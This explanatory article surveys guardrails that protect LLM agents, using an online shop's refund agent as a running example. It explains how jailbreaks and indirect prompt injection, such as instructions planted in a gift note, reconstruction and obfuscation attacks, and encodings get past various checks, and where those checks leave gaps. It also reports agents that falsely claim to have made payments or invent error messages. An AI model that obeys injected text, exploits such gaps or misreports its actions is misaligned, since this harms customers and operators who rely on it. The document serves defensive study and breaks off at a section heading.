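# Global and in-agent guardrails against jailbreaks, and what still gets past them

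## What guardrails are, where they sit and how their success is measured

A guardrail is a check, separate from a language model's own training, that can allow, question, change or block what enters the model, what it writes or what it does through other software. Developers train large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, but users keep finding inputs that get past this training. A guardrail gives the application another chance to stop the harm. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a set of objects, such as a model's input and output, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce the risks they carry. The paper attributes the adoption of guardrails partly to the models' size and closed source, since a company can put a check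 around a model even if it can't inspect or change the model's internals.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". They do this by calling tools, which are functions in other software that search a database, send an email or pay out money. Guardrails for agents can be global or in-agent. A global guardrail covers a whole application, checking what enters, what leaves and what passes between the application's agents. An in-agent guardrail works inside a single agent's loop and checks inputs, tool calls, tool results and replies as they occur.

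### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop used by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A program called the harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final answer. When the user replies, the harness sends the model the new message along with the earlier messages and tool calls.

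This design matters for security in two ways. First, the model only writes requests, which ordinary code carries out, so a developer can check each request before it runs. Second, whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text the model works from next, no matter who wrote it.

For example, an online shop might run a customer-service agent with one tool that looks up orders and another that issues refunds. The shop gives refunds only for damaged goods, and only within 30 days of delivery. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The model requests a look-up, the harness runs it, and the order record (item, price, delivery date, the buyer's gift note) enters the context, which is all the text the model reads at each step. The model then requests a $60 refund, the harness sends the payment, and the model tells the customer that the money is on its way.

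### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its rules forbid. A customer who talks the refund agent into refunding a lamp on day 200 has jailbroken it. Prompt injection is text that a model obeys as an instruction against the wishes of its user or operator. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document or a tool result, in which case the attacker may never talk to the agent. For example, someone can plant an instruction in a gift note, which enters the context when the agent looks up the order.

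Willison (2024), a programmer, complained on his blog that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and researchers still draw the line in different places. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) distinguishes the two by their objective. Injection takes over a system's task, while jailbreaking gets past its safety rules to produce forbidden content. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a survey that also orders its field), separate the route of an attack from its aim. The route may be the user's prompt, a retrieved page, the agent's memory, a tool output or a message from another agent. They count an injection as a jailbreak only when it bypasses an explicit safety policy and so causes prohibited text, reasoning, storage or tool use. Under this definition, a gift note that makes the refund agent look up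 the wrong order is only an injection. If the note triggers a refund that the shop's rules forbid, and those rules are part of the agent's policy, it is also a jailbreak.

Studies of agent guardrails often test both jailbreaks and prompt injection, partly because the two overlap and partly because agents are exposed to both. A model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, and according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. Training a model to give more weight to marked, trusted instructions lowers the risk of injection but does not remove it. Injection affects agents more than chatbots because agents routinely read web pages, emails and database records. The same survey cites a benchmark of 1,054 injection cases in which about one attack in four succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4 (2023).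 Agents also seem easier to jailbreak. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites work that found them significantly more vulnerable to jailbreaks than their underlying models.

A developer also cannot assume that a defence against jailbreaks covers prompt injection. In *SoK*, an earlier systematization of jailbreak guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested several guardrails that are themselves LLMs on 203 prompt injection samples. The injections did not divert the guardrails from checking for harm, but the guardrails had modest success at best in detecting them.

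### Where the checks sit

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Oracle with guardrails in both positions. The system treats everything that happens in an application as a series of events, each with a type, sender, receiver, content and context. A guardrail takes in an event, the events before it and the owner's policy, and returns a verdict. On the refund agent, the checkpoints are placed as follows.

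| Event | Position | What a guardrail could do there |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's message enters the application | Global | Stop abusive or manipulative messages before any agent receives them |
| The service agent passes a case to a separate payments agent | Global | Check that this route exists and that the message fits the receiver's role |
| The agent takes up the customer's message | In-agent | Look for attempts to override the agent's instructions |
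| The order record returns from the look-up tool | In-agent | Look for planted instructions in the gift note before the model reads it |
| The model requests a refund | In-agent | Compare amount and date with the order and the shop's rules before money moves |
| The agent drafts its reply | In-agent | Compare what the reply promises with the record of tool calls |
| The reply leaves the application | Global | Remove personal data or forbidden content |

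In-agent guardrails need access to the agent's loop. If the shop buys its payments agent from another company and can only exchange messages with it, the shop can check those messages but not the tool calls behind them. Kachuee and colleagues call such an agent opaque and concede that a check at its boundary cannot undo what has already happened inside it.

Their system has four verdicts. *Allow* lets the event through, *block* stops it, *reflection* sends the agent feedback so that it can correct course, and *confirmation* pauses the event until the user approves. If guardrails disagree about an event, the strictest verdict applies. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* similarly advises developers to let end users review and confirm every operation of certain tools, including reads. Such approval makes sense against an injection, where the user is the victim and has reason to refuse, but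 not against a jailbreak of the refund agent, where the customer wants the payment. Someone on the shop's staff has to approve it instead. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, a summary of OpenAI's guide to agents, lists large refunds among the decisions that an agent should hand to a human.

Real customer-service systems combine these pieces. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers and routes them to the right team. Amazon's Bedrock service filters harmful and manipulative content, and other input checks block unauthorised product requests, attempts to probe internal processes, and messages in languages other than English. A separate agent watches for signs that a customer is vulnerable and steers them towards a specialist team by phone.

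The earliest of these guardrails checked only text. Moderation filters such as the Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation model, described in papers from 2022 and 2023, are classifiers that estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that Nvidia released in 2023, added control over the course of a conversation. Dong and colleagues explain that developers write permitted dialogue flows in a small programming language, and the system matches each message to the nearest stored example before an LLM determines the user's intent, the next step and the reply. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to sort inputs and outputs into categories of harm, which developers can rewrite. Over the next year and a half, researchers built guardrails that reason about a request before judging it, or that read the protected model's internal signals.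 The tools that Kachuee and colleagues list from 2025 and 2026 check what agents do. LlamaFirewall (2025) combines checks for injection, alignment and unsafe code; FIDES (2025) keeps untrusted data away from the part of the agent that plans; ToolSafe (2026) assesses each tool call and returns corrective feedback; and AgentDoG (2026) audits an agent's full sequence of actions.

### When an attack counts as successful

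Wang and colleagues state the condition formally. Let $P$ be the attacker's prompt, $R$ the model's response and $G$ the harmful objective. A judge determines whether $R$ meets $G$; in their experiments the judge was another model, GPT-4o, which scored responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted. A guardrail's assessment of a text is either *allow* or *block*. If the guardrail inspects the prompt, the attack succeeds if and only if

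$$\text{Assess}(\text{guardrail}, P) = \text{allow} \;\wedge\; \text{JUDGE}(R, G) = \text{True}.$$

For a guardrail that inspects the output, $R$ replaces $P$ in the first half. An attack counts as successful only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model's own training.

Attacks can therefore have a low success rate even when the guardrail contributes nothing. Wang and colleagues sent 315 harmful prompts in Bengali to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with Llama Guard checking the prompts first. Llama Guard let 95.2% of them (about 300) through, but only 4.4% of the attacks succeeded, the same rate as without Llama Guard. The apparent protection came entirely from the model, which either refused or answered with too little harmful detail to get the judge's top score. For this reason, Wang and colleagues report a "pass guardrail rate" alongside the success rate, and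 Mia and colleagues want evaluators to report how much safety a guardrail adds to the model's own.

The same measurements are needed when an application checks both inputs and outputs. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measures the share of jailbreak prompts its input detector misses, then the share of those its output detector catches, since many prompts never reach the output stage. If the input check misses 10% and the output check catches 80% of the misses, 2% get through. The output check receives only prompts that were hard enough to pass the input check, so an 80% catch rate may be better than it looks.

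*ChannelGuard* (2026) found that, across five agent models, safe outcomes in systems with no added defence came sometimes from the model provider's filter, sometimes from the agent model and sometimes merely from inconsistent model behaviour. A developer who switches provider could lose that protection without changing any code. The paper recommends that safety evaluations report which layer stopped each attack.

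Wang and colleagues' condition concerns a response, but the harmful result with an agent is often an action, so the judge has to examine the record of tool calls as well as the reply. Suppose an output filter replaces the refund agent's message with an apology, but only after the harness has sent the money. A judge that reads only replies would count this as a successful defence. In their experiments, Mia and colleagues found that planning, memory and tool use could remain unsafe while a filter cleaned up the final answer.

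### The measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, as the study defines that goal. Researchers compare the rate with and without a guardrail and report the fall either in percentage points or as a relative reduction, which divides the fall by the starting rate. With MAS-Guard around one agent model, the rate fell from 27.1% to 4.8%. That is 22.3 percentage points, and

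$$\frac{27.1 - 4.8}{27.1} \approx 0.823,$$

a relative reduction of 82.3%. The relative figure hides the starting point: a fall from 1% to 0.18% is also a reduction of 82%. It hides the remainder too. At 4.8%, about one attempt in 21 still works, and an attacker who made 20 independent attempts at that rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are seldom independent. In an adaptive attack the attacker revises the attack in response to what the guardrail blocks, and a rate from a fixed set of attacks does not measure how well a guardrail holds up against that.

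Success rates from different studies are rarely comparable because the attacker's goal varies widely between them. Among the benchmarks in *MAS-Guard*, an attack in Agent Security Bench succeeds when the agent executes a particular malicious tool. In AgentLeak, an attack succeeds when sensitive information leaks through any of four channels. OverThink tests attacks that make a model do unnecessary reasoning. These succeed when the model uses at least twice as many reasoning tokens (units of text) as on the clean version of the same question, and at least 256 more. An average over such benchmarks is useful for ranking guardrails tested on the same mixture, but it doesn't estimate how often an attack on a real shop would succeed.

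A guardrail that blocked every refund would reduce attack success to zero, but it would leave the shop with a useless agent. Guardrails are therefore also judged on utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with the guardrail on. Kachuee and colleagues look for the guardrail with the lowest attack success among those whose utility stays at or above a floor, which they set at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the unguarded agent's utility. They measure utility only in episodes without an attack, so their test doesn't show whether the refund agent would still refund an honest customer after reading a poisoned gift note.

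A false positive is a legitimate request or action that a guardrail flags or blocks. The rate depends heavily on which legitimate requests the testers choose. Wang and colleagues used both everyday instructions and OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic. One version of the SelfDefend guardrail flagged 22.1% of the OR-Bench prompts, while the worst guardrail on the everyday instructions, Gradient Cuff, flagged 8.3%. Even a small rate adds up when an agent's task involves many events. At a rate of 1%, roughly 18% of tasks with 20 legitimate events will have at least one false positive, assuming that the errors are independent. Whether the task then fails depends on the guardrail's verdict, since an agent may recover from feedback where it could not recover from a block.

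Guardrails also take time and computing power, and in a loop they can do so at every step. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested six guardrails on agents that act in physical settings and found a consistent trade-off between defence, usability and efficiency.

### Disguised requests and false commitments

Suppose a customer wants a refund that the shop's rules forbid. A paraphrase makes the same request in other words. An encoding keeps the request but disguises its characters, for example with a cipher. Semantic reframing keeps the forbidden goal but presents it as a different, legitimate kind of request or text. For example, the customer might describe the payment as the correction of a bookkeeping error.

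Paraphrase, encoding and reframing call for different defences. A guardrail that looks for known phrases is weak against paraphrase. The gates in *ChannelGuard*, which relied on a fixed phrase list, blocked every tool-poisoning attack in the tests when they checked tool outputs, but attacks in new wording got past them. Checking the meaning of the text can catch many paraphrases, and decoding the text first can catch many encodings. Reframing is harder to catch because the request may be legitimate as worded. Shops do correct bookkeeping errors, for example, so a guardrail needs information from outside the wording, such as whether the accounts contain an error.

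Published taxonomies tend to group together attacks that these distinctions separate. Wang and colleagues use "implicit jailbreaks" to cover encoding, translation, word substitution and splitting a request into innocuous parts. Mia and colleagues put attacks that mask sensitive words in the same group as attacks that recast a request as a programming task. A success rate for either group mixes several effects, and readers cannot work out from it how much is due to reframing.

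An agent makes a false commitment when it promises or concedes something it cannot deliver or is not allowed to offer, or when it reports an action it has not carried out. The refund agent makes one if it tells the customer that $60 is on its way when the record contains no refund call. It makes another if it promises a refund on day 45, which the shop's rules forbid. Neither requires an attacker, and an agent that resists attacks can still make false commitments. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) describes a banking agent that had withstood several injection attempts but still invented error messages.

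The Codex agent loop, as Bolin describes it, has no step that checks such claims against the tool record. Each turn ends with a message to the user, such as Bolin's example "I added the architecture.md you asked for", which the model generates in the same way as the rest of its output. If the refund agent reports a payment that it never requested, a guardrail on tool calls has no call to inspect, and a filter for harmful content has only a polite message about $60 to check.

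## How guardrails around the whole application work

The simplest global guardrail puts one classifier in front of the model and another behind it. Suppose a student asks a chatbot which cleaning products she should store apart. The input classifier gives her message a score that estimates how likely it is to break the application's policy. The score is low, so the application passes the message to the model, and the output classifier then scores the model's answer. If either score were too high, the student would get a stock refusal instead. Wang and colleagues point out that refusing at the input also saves computing power, because the model never runs.

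Chatbots show their replies word by word, so an output classifier that waited for the complete reply would leave the student looking at an empty screen until the model had finished. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, avoided this delay. Its output classifier gives a new score after each token, estimating from the reply so far whether the whole reply will be harmful. Once a score crosses the threshold, the application stops the stream. A fault in the surrounding software can delay that stop. In a test with outside attackers, one such fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

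### From a score to a decision

The classifier only supplies a number. The application's owner sets the threshold above which the application blocks, and so chooses which errors the guardrail will make. At a low threshold it stops more attacks and also more students with questions about bleach. A high threshold has the reverse effect. A system with two classifiers has two thresholds, $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs and kept the one that solved

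$$\max_{t_{\text{in}},\,t_{\text{out}}} \text{TPR}(t_{\text{in}}, t_{\text{out}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FPR}_k(t_{\text{in}}, t_{\text{out}}) \le c_k .$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the system blocks. $\text{FPR}_k$ is the system's false positive rate on the $k$-th collection of legitimate requests, and $c_k$ is the limit on that rate. The limit was 0.5 percentage points above the unguarded model's rate for multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and 5 points above it for OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic.

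A system that puts robustness first can refuse a large share of legitimate traffic. Anthropic's prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat site. An improved version for the same subjects had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. Another, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The thresholds don't explain the whole drop, since Sharma and colleagues also expanded the list of permitted content and the methods for varying the training data. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so the student would have been more likely to be refused than someone asking for a recipe.

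### From a written policy to a trained classifier

Anthropic's classifiers start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. The version for chemical weapons lists purifying restricted chemicals as blocked and explaining high-school chemistry as allowed. The allowed categories are meant to keep the classifier from blocking the whole subject.

Language models then turn the list into training data. A model that Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests for every category, then harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any refusals. Automated transformations translate the text, paraphrase it or wrap it in known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and contractors supply more harmless text. At a fixed false positive rate, the classifiers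 generally caught more attacks when they had more training data, more kinds of transformation or a larger underlying model.

The output classifier is the harder one to train because each label describes a complete exchange, while the classifier has to score fragments. Let $z_t$ be its raw score at token $t$, and let $\sigma$ be the function that converts a raw score into a probability. Training on each $\sigma(z_t)$ separately is stable, but it ignores the fact that one high score ends the reply for good. Training on the highest score so far matches the way the application uses the scores, but it can make learning unstable. Anthropic blended the two:

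$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau).$$

The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, so the classifier starts with the stable version and ends with the realistic one.

Sharma and colleagues also tried instructing an ordinary Claude model to act as the classifier instead of training one. The trained classifiers refused fewer legitimate requests and needed less computing power, partly because they used a smaller model. They still added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the chatbot.

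### Judging a reply together with its conversation

When input and output are checked separately, neither check covers the whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two kinds of attack that exploited this weakness. In reconstruction attacks, the attacker scatters a forbidden request across a harmless-looking text and has the model put it back together. In output obfuscation, the attacker has the model disguise its reply, sometimes so that only someone who has read the prompt can understand it.

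Anthropic's answer was an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt alone, then repeatedly scores the growing reply together with the conversation before it. A scattered request often became detectable once the model started to reassemble it. The existing input classifier worked well without special training when it was given the reply too. In red-team tests, the exchange classifier had about half as many serious failures per query as the old pair of classifiers. It also used about 50% more compute, because a larger model had to process every reply.

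### Cheap checks before costly ones

Most exchanges are harmless, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computing power. Anthropic therefore built a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier scores every exchange and passes the doubtful ones to a better classifier that needs more computing power. The first classifier's threshold can be low because a false positive at that stage uses some computing time but doesn't annoy a user.

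In the first version, the small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one, which had to process about 10% of the traffic. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of $\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \approx 0.43$ units. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that, so any further saving had to come from there.

The developers replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses work that the protected model has already done. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability:

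$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b),$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the activations at token $t$, and training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. For one open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

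A probe this simple may react to a single odd token, which would end the reply in a streaming system. During training, the developers averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time so that only a sustained signal counts. They also gave most weight to the positions where the probe most confidently predicted harm. Without that weighting, the probe would learn to treat harmless openings as suspicious because some replies that begin that way become harmful.

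In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of the traffic. The decision on an escalated exchange combines both raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or roughly one in every 110 escalated exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues compare the system with its predecessors as follows.

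| System | Computing cost of the guardrail (old pair = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is very large, although some of it came from newer models and more efficient software. The improvement in refusals is less impressive. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but their own newer implementation of that design refused only 0.073%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. A shop that rents its model over the internet usually can't copy the design because it has no access to the activations that a probe needs.

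### Models that read the policy at run time

A developer who wants to change what a constitutional classifier blocks has to revise the constitution, generate new data and retrain the classifier. Other models take the policy as part of their input. *PAM* (2025) describes the general design, in which the model processes the full text of a policy alongside the content, then returns a classification and its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, which anyone may download and modify.

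With such a model, the refund shop could add an exception to its rules and enforce it the same day. It could also start from someone else's policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made rules for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. The policy's wording now determines part of the guardrail's behavior that training data determined before, so a vague rule can weaken the guardrail directly. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* advises on how to write a policy and how long to make it.

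In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the main internal test gives a model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if it classifies the text correctly under all of them. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models did better than gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that guardrail models that reasoned before classifying did 3–4% better on custom policies than models that did not, and that limiting them to one sentence of reasoning made them worse. The paper recommends turning reasoning off for categories the model was trained on.

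According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled data sets can still outperform reasoning models on some complex risks, and that reasoning models can be too slow and use too much computing power to run all the time. A cascade of classifiers reduces the computing power needed. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's own systems first run a fast classifier that looks for high-risk topics, such as biology, and run the more computationally demanding one only when necessary.

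### A growing store of known attacks

The system in *GuardrailAgent* can also be updated without retraining, but it works from examples of attacks. It stores about 2,400 jailbreak prompts, summaries of the strategies in 30 research papers, and about 900 replies that successful jailbreaks produced. One tool first scores a new prompt's similarity to the three closest stored prompts. If that tool doesn't flag the prompt, a second tool compares it with the strategy summaries, which can reveal a familiar trick in new wording. Prompts that pass both tools reach the model. Unless the model refuses, an output check compares its answer with the stored replies.

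The system regularly searches for new data sets and papers to add. When the input check misses an attack that the output check catches, the system also adds that prompt to the store. With an initially empty store and no outside material, the input check's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. Detection improved quickly for attacks that reuse a fixed template, but much less for attacks that another model rewrites over many rounds, since these resemble one another less.

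This loop can only learn from attacks that the output check catches. Among prompts that had drawn harmful answers from one test model, the input check missed 13.7%, and the output check caught 15.9% of those misses. The rest, about five in six, added nothing to the store.

The store can also contain bad examples. The system wrongly flagged 16 of 1,000 benign prompts, including a travel-guide role-play prompt that asked for a one-day itinerary in Rome. That prompt matched an entry in a public collection of jailbreak prompts, and the published excerpt of that entry is also a request for a travel itinerary. The developers attribute such errors to conservative matching. The way the store grows probably contributes too, because the system chooses data sets by popularity and adds their contents without human review.

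The input check took 6.8 seconds on average and the output check another 3.6, mostly spent waiting for the external language model that runs them. The checks are therefore far too slow to score a reply token by token.

### Charters and routes for several agents

The checks described so far apply to text that passes between a user and a model. In an application with several agents, whether a message is acceptable can also depend on which agent sent it. A request for a customer's address is routine from the agent that arranges deliveries but suspicious from the agent that writes product descriptions.

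MAS-Guard, the Oracle system, adds a system layer that complements the checks inside individual agents. The application's owner writes an Agent Charter for each role, describing its purpose and its capabilities, such as running code or using the internet. The Charter also lists the accepted formats, the forbidden types of content and the permitted or forbidden topics, separately for incoming and outgoing messages. The Control Plane then applies the Charters to the running application. It records which agent has which Charter, which agents may contact each other, which checks run on each kind of event and what happens after a violation.

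A refund shop with separate service and payments agents might have these rules:

| Rule | Where the owner writes it | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the service agent may send cases to the payments agent | Control Plane, routes | Code |
| Cases arrive as structured data, never as free text | Charter, accepted formats | Code |
| The payments agent may not use the internet | Charter, capabilities | Code, using signals from the running system |
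| No passwords or card numbers in outgoing messages | Charter, forbidden content | A pattern scanner or a classifier |
| No payments for anything except damaged goods | Charter, topics | A language model |

When the service agent sends a case, the Control Plane first checks whether the route is allowed. A ban overrides a permission, and a fallback rule covers any route the owner didn't list. If the route is allowed, the message must still satisfy the sender's rules for outgoing messages and the receiver's rules for incoming ones. An attacker can't change these rules by changing an agent's description of itself, because the rules are in the Charter, which belongs to the application's owner and sits outside the agent.

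Kachuee and colleagues prefer code-based checks wherever they are sufficient, since code takes little compute and doesn't have to interpret anyone's intent. On their own, however, these checks barely lowered attack success, because many attacks used permitted routes and valid formats. In one test, someone claiming to be a director of e-learning expanded a quiz task for one student into a request for every student's records. The message passed the format and capability checks, and only the check comparing its meaning with the Charter stopped it. Checks on meaning can also block harmless messages, and one blocked a document request that contained only authorised information.

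Both kinds of check depend on the quality of the Charters. For the experiments, a language model drafted them from each benchmark's documentation and sample cases. In one benchmark on leaks of private data, every case came with its own list of permitted and forbidden fields, a more precise policy than most businesses probably have.

### Four verdicts, one decision

Each check in MAS-Guard reports only whether it found a violation and why. The owner decides in advance which verdict follows. The shop might choose *reflection* for a message that strays from the agent's task, so that the agent can try again, *confirmation* for an unusually large refund and *block* for a leaked card number. An event without a violation gets *allow*. When verdicts differ, the strictest applies, in the order

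$$\text{block} \succ \text{confirmation} \succ \text{reflection} \succ \text{allow}.$$

The strictest verdict applies, so if three checks allow a refund and a fourth requires confirmation, the payment is held until it is confirmed. The owner can work out the result from the individual verdicts because there is no vote and no further model to decide between them. The drawback is that false positives add up across checks, as they do across the events of a task, because an additional check can make the system stricter but never more lenient.

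A wrong block can also cause problems in later steps. In a harmless test case, a rival guardrail, AgentDoG-1.5, blocked an internal message containing the results of a database query. The notification agent sent its email anyway and told the recipient that the data were unavailable.

An owner can find such problems early by running the Control Plane in shadow mode, which records the verdicts without enforcing them. The owner can also set a time limit for the checks, after which the system cancels any unfinished ones and lets the event through. This keeps the application running, but it could help an attacker who finds a way to slow the checks.

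### What happens out of sight

The system layer can act only on events that pass through the software connecting the agents, and Kachuee and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised this software. If an agent is opaque, such as a payments agent that the shop rents from another company, the layer can inspect only its incoming and outgoing messages. Between receiving a valid case and returning a valid confirmation, the agent may have obeyed an instruction planted in a document, saved a false note to its memory or called a tool the shop doesn't know about. The Charter may forbid internet access, but the Control Plane can enforce that rule only if it receives some sign of the access.

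AgentLeak, the benchmark on leaks of private data, defines seven channels through which information can escape. In their own tests, the researchers monitored final answers, messages between agents, tool inputs and tool outputs, but not shared memory, logs or the files that agents produce.

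## How guardrails inside an agent's loop work

An in-agent guardrail works between the model's request and the code that carries it out, so it can stop a payment before any money moves. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, formulate its job as a decision at every step $t$ of an agent's run. The guardrail $\mathcal{G}$ receives

$$x_t = (e, \mathcal{H}_t, a_t),$$

where $e$ is the agent's task, $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the history of what the agent has observed and done so far, and $a_t$ is the action it proposes. Before the action runs, the guardrail returns

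$$d_t = \mathcal{G}(x_t) \in \{\text{pass}, \text{hold}, \text{block}\}.$$

*Pass* lets the harness run the action, and *block* prevents it. *Hold* interrupts the run when the evidence is weak or has built up over several steps, so the application can, for example, ask a staff member.

The history matters because the same action can be right or wrong depending on it. For the refund agent, $a_t$ might be a refund of 60 dollars for a lamp. The request looks the same on day 10 as on day 45, and only the order record in $\mathcal{H}_t$ contains the delivery date. The formula covers only actions, but several in-agent guardrails also act on text before it enters the history. They differ a good deal in how much of the task, history and action they take into account.

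### Rules in the agent's prompt

The shop can start by writing its refund rules into the agent's standing instructions. Two methods that Kachuee and colleagues tested also separate outside text from the shop's own. The sandwich defence adds a reminder of the task after each piece of untrusted text. The delimiter defence puts untrusted text between tags and tells the model to treat it as data.

Neither method can stop a tool call. Both rely on the model following the shop's instructions while the attacker's text is in the same context, and models don't do that reliably.

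### The three checks in A-Guard

A-Guard is the part of MAS-Guard that works inside an agent, below the system layer, which contains the Charters and routes. It has three checks, which Kachuee and colleagues call experts. All three use Gemma 4, an open model from Google, regardless of which model runs the agent, but each has its own instructions. Ordinary code picks the expert based on the type of event.

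| Expert | Runs on | What it receives | Verdict on a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompt injection | A user's message | The latest message only | Block |
| Tool-result prompt injection | A tool result | Recent tool results, with the user's latest message as background | Block |
| Sensitive unintended tool call | A tool call, unless the developer has marked the tool as read-only | The earlier conversation, the proposed call and the tool's description, but not the call's arguments | Confirmation |

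Suppose the customer writes that the lamp arrived broken. The first expert checks for an attempt to override the agent's instructions, extract hidden ones or weaken its safety rules, and finds nothing. The model then requests the order record. That call needs no check if the shop has marked the look-up tool as read-only. When the record comes back, the second expert checks it for text that works as a live instruction to the agent. Quoted text and ordinary content are allowed, so a birthday greeting in the gift note gets through. If the note contains a live instruction, A-Guard blocks the whole tool result, so the agent doesn't get the delivery date either.

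The model then requests the refund. The third expert compares the call with what the user wants and reports a violation only if the call clearly doesn't fit the task, or if the user never asked for it or has rejected it. This test suits injections better than jailbreaks, since a customer who wants a forbidden refund has asked for that call. Kachuee and colleagues state that the expert doesn't assess whether the arguments are correct, whether the destination is authorised or whether the call follows the application's business rules. A refund of 600 dollars instead of 60, or one on day 45, could therefore pass. The shop would have to enforce those limits elsewhere.

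No expert checks the last event, the reply. A-Guard's design has a place for such a check, but the published version leaves it empty, so a false report of a payment would reach the customer. Messages to other agents can also get through. In one test, an assistant sent a reviewer an ordinary draft letter that contained a made-up social security number and a request to remember it. A-Guard on its own allowed the message, but the system layer's check on meaning stopped it.

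All three experts also allow ambiguous cases, which is sensible for a shop whose customers are mostly honest but also helps an attacker who can make a case look ambiguous. An automated procedure repeatedly revised their instructions, using 2,200 samples from other benchmarks. It looked for the best balance between catching attacks and passing legitimate events, and aimed to keep the false positive rate at or below 1%. Each expert works from at most the latest 16 messages, so in a long session it could lose an early warning sign or the message in which the user gave permission.

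### Removing the instruction and keeping the record

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing only the words in a tool result that address an AI, so that one line in a gift note doesn't block a whole order record. The proposal is based on an old principle of computer security, that data should not contain executable instructions. On this view, a guardrail doesn't need to work out whether an instruction in a tool result is malicious, because no instruction to an AI belongs there.

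CommandSans is a small language model that labels whether each token of a tool result is part of such an instruction. The application deletes the tokens that are and passes on the rest, so the refund agent still receives the item, the price and the delivery date. A false positive removes a few words instead of the whole record.

Das and colleagues deliberately kept the model small, at about 279 million parameters. A large model used to find instructions in a text might follow them, which would open the guardrail to the attack it is supposed to stop. The small model is less vulnerable because it can only label tokens.

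Unusually, the basic version of the training data contains no attacks. Realistic injections are hard to collect in large numbers, while ordinary instructions are plentiful. GPT-4 marked the instructions to an AI in 4,000 ordinary samples, half from a collection of tool calls and half from a collection of questions and instructions for chatbots. The researchers checked 100 samples from each labelling run by hand and found errors in fewer than 5% on average. A second version adds 5,431 artificial tool results containing injections. Its training also inserts random characters and web-page tags into the text, probably to make the model less sensitive to odd formatting.

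The labels separate instructions to an AI from instructions to a person, since emails and order notes are full of requests to people. A sentence like "Please mail the form to my office" is left in the text. This is necessary, but it may leave a gap in a shop where the agent has taken over a clerk's job, because a note that seems to address the clerk may still influence the agent. CommandSans also assumes that the user is honest. It cleans only tool results, so it does nothing about a customer who lies in the chat.

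### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

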